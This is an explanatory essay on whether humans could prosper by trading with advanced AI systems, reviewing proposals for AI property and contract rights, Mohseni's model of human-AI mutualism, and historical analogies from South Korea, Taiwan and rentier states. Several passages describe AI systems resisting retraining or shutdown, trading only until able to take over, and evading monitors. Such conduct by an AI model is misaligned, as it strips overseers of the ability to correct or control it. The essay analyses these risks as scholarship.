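The fullest argument that humans could prosper by doing business with AI systems comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They start from the danger of conflict. Under today's law an AI system is property, and its owner may retrain it or switch it off. An AI system whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

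In one illustration, humans and AIs each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking, and it can keep trading. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade encourages peace among humans. For example, Indian cities where Hindus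 and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today.

Salib and Goldstein's argument requires human work to stay valuable. They think it could, even if AIs became better than people at everything, because of *comparative advantage*, which means you gain by leaving a task to someone else if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to do $1,000 worth of research or to check ten legal forms, while a person can check two forms an hour. Each form the AI checks costs it $100 of research. It gains by paying a person anything less than $100 per form, so the person could earn almost $200 an hour.

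Other optimists rely on property law. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their computing resources and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that AIs would keep to such a bargain partly because it would protect them from one another. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also favours letting AIs own themselves and make contracts, but admits that this looks risky. If AIs needed secure property for their own dealings, they might respect human property too. Humans could then live on rent and dividends even if nobody wanted their work.

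### What these arguments leave open

In the sum of 5,001, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would only mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and attacking would yield more. With thousands of trades a day, the ordinary discount on each one would be far smaller than 0.1 percent. A steady fall in what humans have to offer would be more serious, because it would also make each trade worth less than the one before.

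Contracts also make peace possible but don't guarantee it. In the final version of the game, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1,000) than by trying to trade (a payoff of 0), so humans and AIs would have to trust each other enough to start trading.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. The person earned up to $200 an hour because computing was scarce. If the AI could add computing at $5 an hour, checking a form would cost it 50 cents, so it would pay a person no more than $1 an hour. Both sides would still gain from the trade, but the person could not live on it. One commenter in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* objects that copying an AI costs almost nothing beyond the computing to run it, and that computing will need less and less energy.

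Taiwan's land reform is a warning that a government can take property from a group with too little power to defend it, even when the economy depends on property rights. The government underpaid the landlords whose estates it broke up, while other owners' property stayed secure enough for an investment boom.

### A model of mutual need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how long trade could keep humans better off. *Mutualism* is a biologist's term for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. *Capability asymmetry* means that the AI is far more capable than humans. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy. Its main terms are:

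- *x*, the share of resources that humans get;
- *s*, how productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI (better medicines and machines raise it);
- *θ* (theta), the AI's independence, or the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help;
- *κ* (kappa), the AI's capability, or how much it achieves with each unit of resources;
- *α* (alpha), the AI's alignment, or how much weight it gives to human wellbeing compared with its own goal.

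Consider an AI that cares nothing for humans, so that *α* is zero. If it takes everything and does without human help, it produces *κθ*. If it leaves humans the share *x* and they cooperate, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from the deal only if:

*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*

An AI would pay humans well if it could do little without them and nothing if it did not need them, however capable it was.

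Before AI, humans had all the resources, with a productivity of 1. To be better off than that, they need *s* times *x* to be more than 1, so their share must exceed 1/*s*. A deal can therefore benefit both sides only if 1/*s* is less than 1 − *θ*. (Humans also need some minimum share to keep working and maintain what the AI depends on. The examples below set it at 1 percent, which is too low to change the results.)

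### Why competition among AIs helps only so far

Competition between AI systems would improve the offer. Suppose two AIs bid for human cooperation, and each would produce 100 units with it and 80 without. One offers humans 5 percent, expecting to keep 95 units. The other offers 10 percent, and they keep outbidding each other until the offer reaches 20 percent. The winner then keeps 80 units, the same amount the loser produces alone, so neither will offer more. Additional bidders would not raise the offer further, because competition gives humans the full value of their help without increasing that value.

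Competition can also be weaker than it looks, because copies of one model, or several models from one company, may bargain as one.

Humans could do much worse if only one AI is bidding. An AI with all the bargaining power need only match what humans would have if talks broke down. If a breakdown would halve their earlier wellbeing, then in the 20 percent example, with *s* at 10, such an AI would leave them with about 38 percent of their former income, while competing AIs would have doubled it. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that cared nothing for humans agreed to one in only 37 percent. These results show how much bargaining power can matter, but they depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so the percentages are not probabilities.

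Rivals at war might offer humans more than Mohseni's limit. If two warring groups of AI systems were equally strong, and any advantage in strength guaranteed victory, human help that added 5 percent to either group's strength would decide the war. Each group would therefore promise humans almost any share of what it won. Frontline states benefited from similar rivalry, since the United States spent far more on South Korea than the country's tiny economy could have been worth to it.

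But the winner would no longer need human help, so humans would have little reason to believe the promise. If they demanded their reward in advance, neither group could give up much more than 5 percent of its strength without losing the advantage it wanted from human help. Humans would do better to ask for things that either group could give with little loss to itself and could not easily take back, such as medical knowledge or designs for machines.

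### A smaller share of a larger economy

A falling share of resources does not have to make humans poorer. In the model, human income is *s* times *x*, where income before AI is 1. The table uses invented figures and assumes that competing AIs pay humans the most they are willing to pay.

| Stage | AI's independence (*θ*) | Productivity in human hands (*s*) | Largest share on offer (1 − *θ*) | Share humans need (1/*s*) | Human income |
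|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 2 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Middle | 80% | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Late | 98% | 25 | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

From the early to the middle stage, the human share falls by two-thirds but productivity rises fivefold, so human income goes up. From the middle to the late stage, the share falls by nine-tenths and productivity rises only 2.5-fold, which leaves humans poorer than they were before AI. Productivity would have had to reach 100 to keep their income at 2. If the AI became fully independent, the human share would be zero, and no rise in productivity would help.

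People in the middle stage might see no sign of trouble, since their income would have been rising for years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar path for wages, which rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every human task.

Money income can also mislead when the prices of necessities rise faster than income. A family might earn $50,000 and spend $20,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If its income tripled while AI companies bid those prices up eightfold, it would earn $150,000 but need $160,000 for the same necessities. Kulveit and colleagues expect that entertainment and other products of mental work could be abundant even as land and energy became too expensive for many people.

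### Humans would compete with one another too

The argument so far assumes that humans bargain as one group, but an AI could play groups of them off against each other. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. South Korea and Taiwan were hard to undercut because no other country could offer the same stretch of frontier.

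Control of something scarce, such as advanced chip production, would protect whoever had it. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control what the AI depends on. They stay better off than before AI until the AI can produce 92 percent of its full output alone, even if it cares nothing for them. The other 95 percent become worse off than before AI much earlier, unless the AI cares about them a great deal. This result depends partly on Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. But the example shows that average human income could rise while most people became poorer.

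The small group would then be in much the same position as a government that leads in AI. Whether everyone else prospered would depend on how the group treated them. The same is true if AI systems never pursue goals of their own and obey their owners.

### When one side is sure to win

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that a deal would last even while both sides gained from it. They argue that an AI that tries to preserve itself might trade with humans while it was too weak to defeat them, but the deal would probably last only until it could take over. In their view, agreements between human groups usually hold because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that peace becomes unsafe if one finds a way to strike without being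 struck back.

Bengio and colleagues compare advanced AI to an invasive species rather than a predator, because companies design AI systems to do what humans do. A predator needs its prey to survive, whereas an invasive species takes over a native species' place. The comparison fits labour better than it fits legal title and consent, at least while AI systems still have to work through human courts.

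Humans might preserve a deal by making conflict damaging to the AI. In the late stage of the table, the AI would give up at most 2 percent of resources for human help, but humans need 4 percent. If humans could also destroy 3 percent of the AI's output in a fight, it might leave them up to 5 percent. Salib and Goldstein mention such a device, a "dead hand" that would destroy resources the AI values if it seized power. But a fixed amount of damage matters less to an AI as its output grows. Relying on such threats would also not be mutualism, because a fully independent AI would do better if humans did not exist.

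An AI whose power is growing cannot easily make a credible promise to pay humans once it no longer needs them. Humans who foresee this may stop its development while they can, even if both sides would have gained from continuing. A binding commitment would solve the problem, but someone would have to enforce it against an AI that might outwit them. Mohseni therefore argues for making commitments early, while humans can still halt the transition.

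### If the AI cares, or has no use for what humans own

An AI that needs nothing from humans might still be generous to them because it values their wellbeing. Mohseni's model shows how much it would have to. Take a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, a capability of 100, and humans whose productivity is 25. It would have to give human wellbeing at least 92 percent of the weight in its decisions and its own goal at most 8 percent. If it became ten times as capable while human productivity stayed the same, human wellbeing would need 99 percent. (The exact percentages depend on the units for measuring the two payoffs.)

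The amount of care required rises only if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that the AI gains more from each extra unit of land or energy as it becomes more capable. If its goal were limited, or if human productivity rose as fast as its capability, much less care would be enough.

Barnett makes a related point, which Mohseni discusses, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If it can get everything it wants without interfering with their property, they keep their existing living standard. But such an AI would leave humans alone rather than support them, so they would not grow rich as its clients.

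Caring AIs would also have to survive competition with selfish ones. Suppose caring AIs give 10 percent of their resources to humans and selfish AIs keep everything. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones spread unless someone punishes them. If monitors catch 30 percent of the selfish AIs and take half of their resources, selfish AIs lose 15 percent on average, which is more than caring AIs give away, so the caring AIs win. If monitors catch only 10 percent, the average loss is 5 percent and the selfish AIs take over. Rivalry between AI systems helps humans when they have something to sell, but it would work against them here.

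### States that stop needing their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose their influence without any AI breaking a deal. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even dictators have reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them too far. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that had to invest in public education, which helped turn them into democracies after two generations. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could tax AI profits instead of wages. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who today can refuse an order.

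The comparison is with the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on outside income, such as oil sales, rather than on its citizens' taxes. Its citizens have less power over it, and it can use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. South Korea in the 1950s was partly such a state, with American aid in place of oil. Protesters still drove Rhee out in 1960, but a government with automated police might have survived the protests.

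Some rentier states have rich citizens. Qatar relies largely on natural gas income and does not tax its citizens' wages. Its citizens are among the richest people in the world, though they cannot vote their rulers out. Most of Qatar's residents are foreign workers, who get far less of the wealth. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy with an effective tax system before it found any, and it has remained one. So the institutions a country has before the outside money arrives seem to matter greatly. This is encouraging for democracies that keep control of AI income from the start. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work and staff its army, and no country has tested what happens when a state does not need its citizens for either.

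Citizens of a state that lived on AI income might be rich but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, as opposed to *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, a rich dependant might control a career and a household but have no part in deciding what the economy is for. South Koreans under Park were in a milder version of this position. Their incomes rose quickly while he decided how the country would industrialise, but the factories could not run without them, and workers used that power in the strikes of 1987.

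### How an AI patron would differ from the United States

Americans were human and had much the same needs as their clients. American families bought Korean shirts and wigs, but AI systems would need neither. They might buy chips, electricity and some human services, but few humans could make a living selling those, and even they would lose their customers once AI systems could supply themselves. American sympathy did not guarantee good treatment, as people in Gwangju learned. But some journalists and members of Congress did take up the cause of people abroad, and AI patrons might have nobody who would do the same for humans.

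American officials also wanted allies that could support themselves, so that aid could end. A group of AI systems facing a dangerous rival might want strong human allies for the same reason. Without a rival, the group would have less reason to want this, since self-supporting humans would use land and energy that it could use itself. A patron that can easily feed and manage its dependants has little reason to make them independent.

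The greatest difference is in how the abilities of patron and client change over time. Poor countries can grow very fast by adopting methods that rich ones have already developed, as South Korea and Taiwan did for decades. The United States trained their engineers, tolerated their tariffs and subsidies for years, and did not stop Park from building the steel mill it had refused to finance. By 2026 it depended on both countries for chips. In Mohseni's terms, the United States became less independent of its clients as they grew richer, while the model assumes that AI will become more independent of humans.

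Humans could learn much from AI systems, but they could not catch up by imitating them, because people cannot run thousands of copies of themselves as an AI can. They might also learn less than the Koreans did. Korean parents paid for secondary school when factories and offices were hiring, but Kulveit and colleagues expect families and companies to invest less in human skills once they think machines will soon do the work, which would make humans easier to replace.

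If an AI stopped needing humans, they would be most likely to keep the gains they could use without its help. Farmers in Taiwan kept better seeds after the American advisers left, and South Korea kept its railways and power stations. Humans could likewise keep cures for diseases and machines they can repair themselves. Income from renting land to an AI, or from working for it, would last only while the AI needed the land or workers, or while something forced it to pay.
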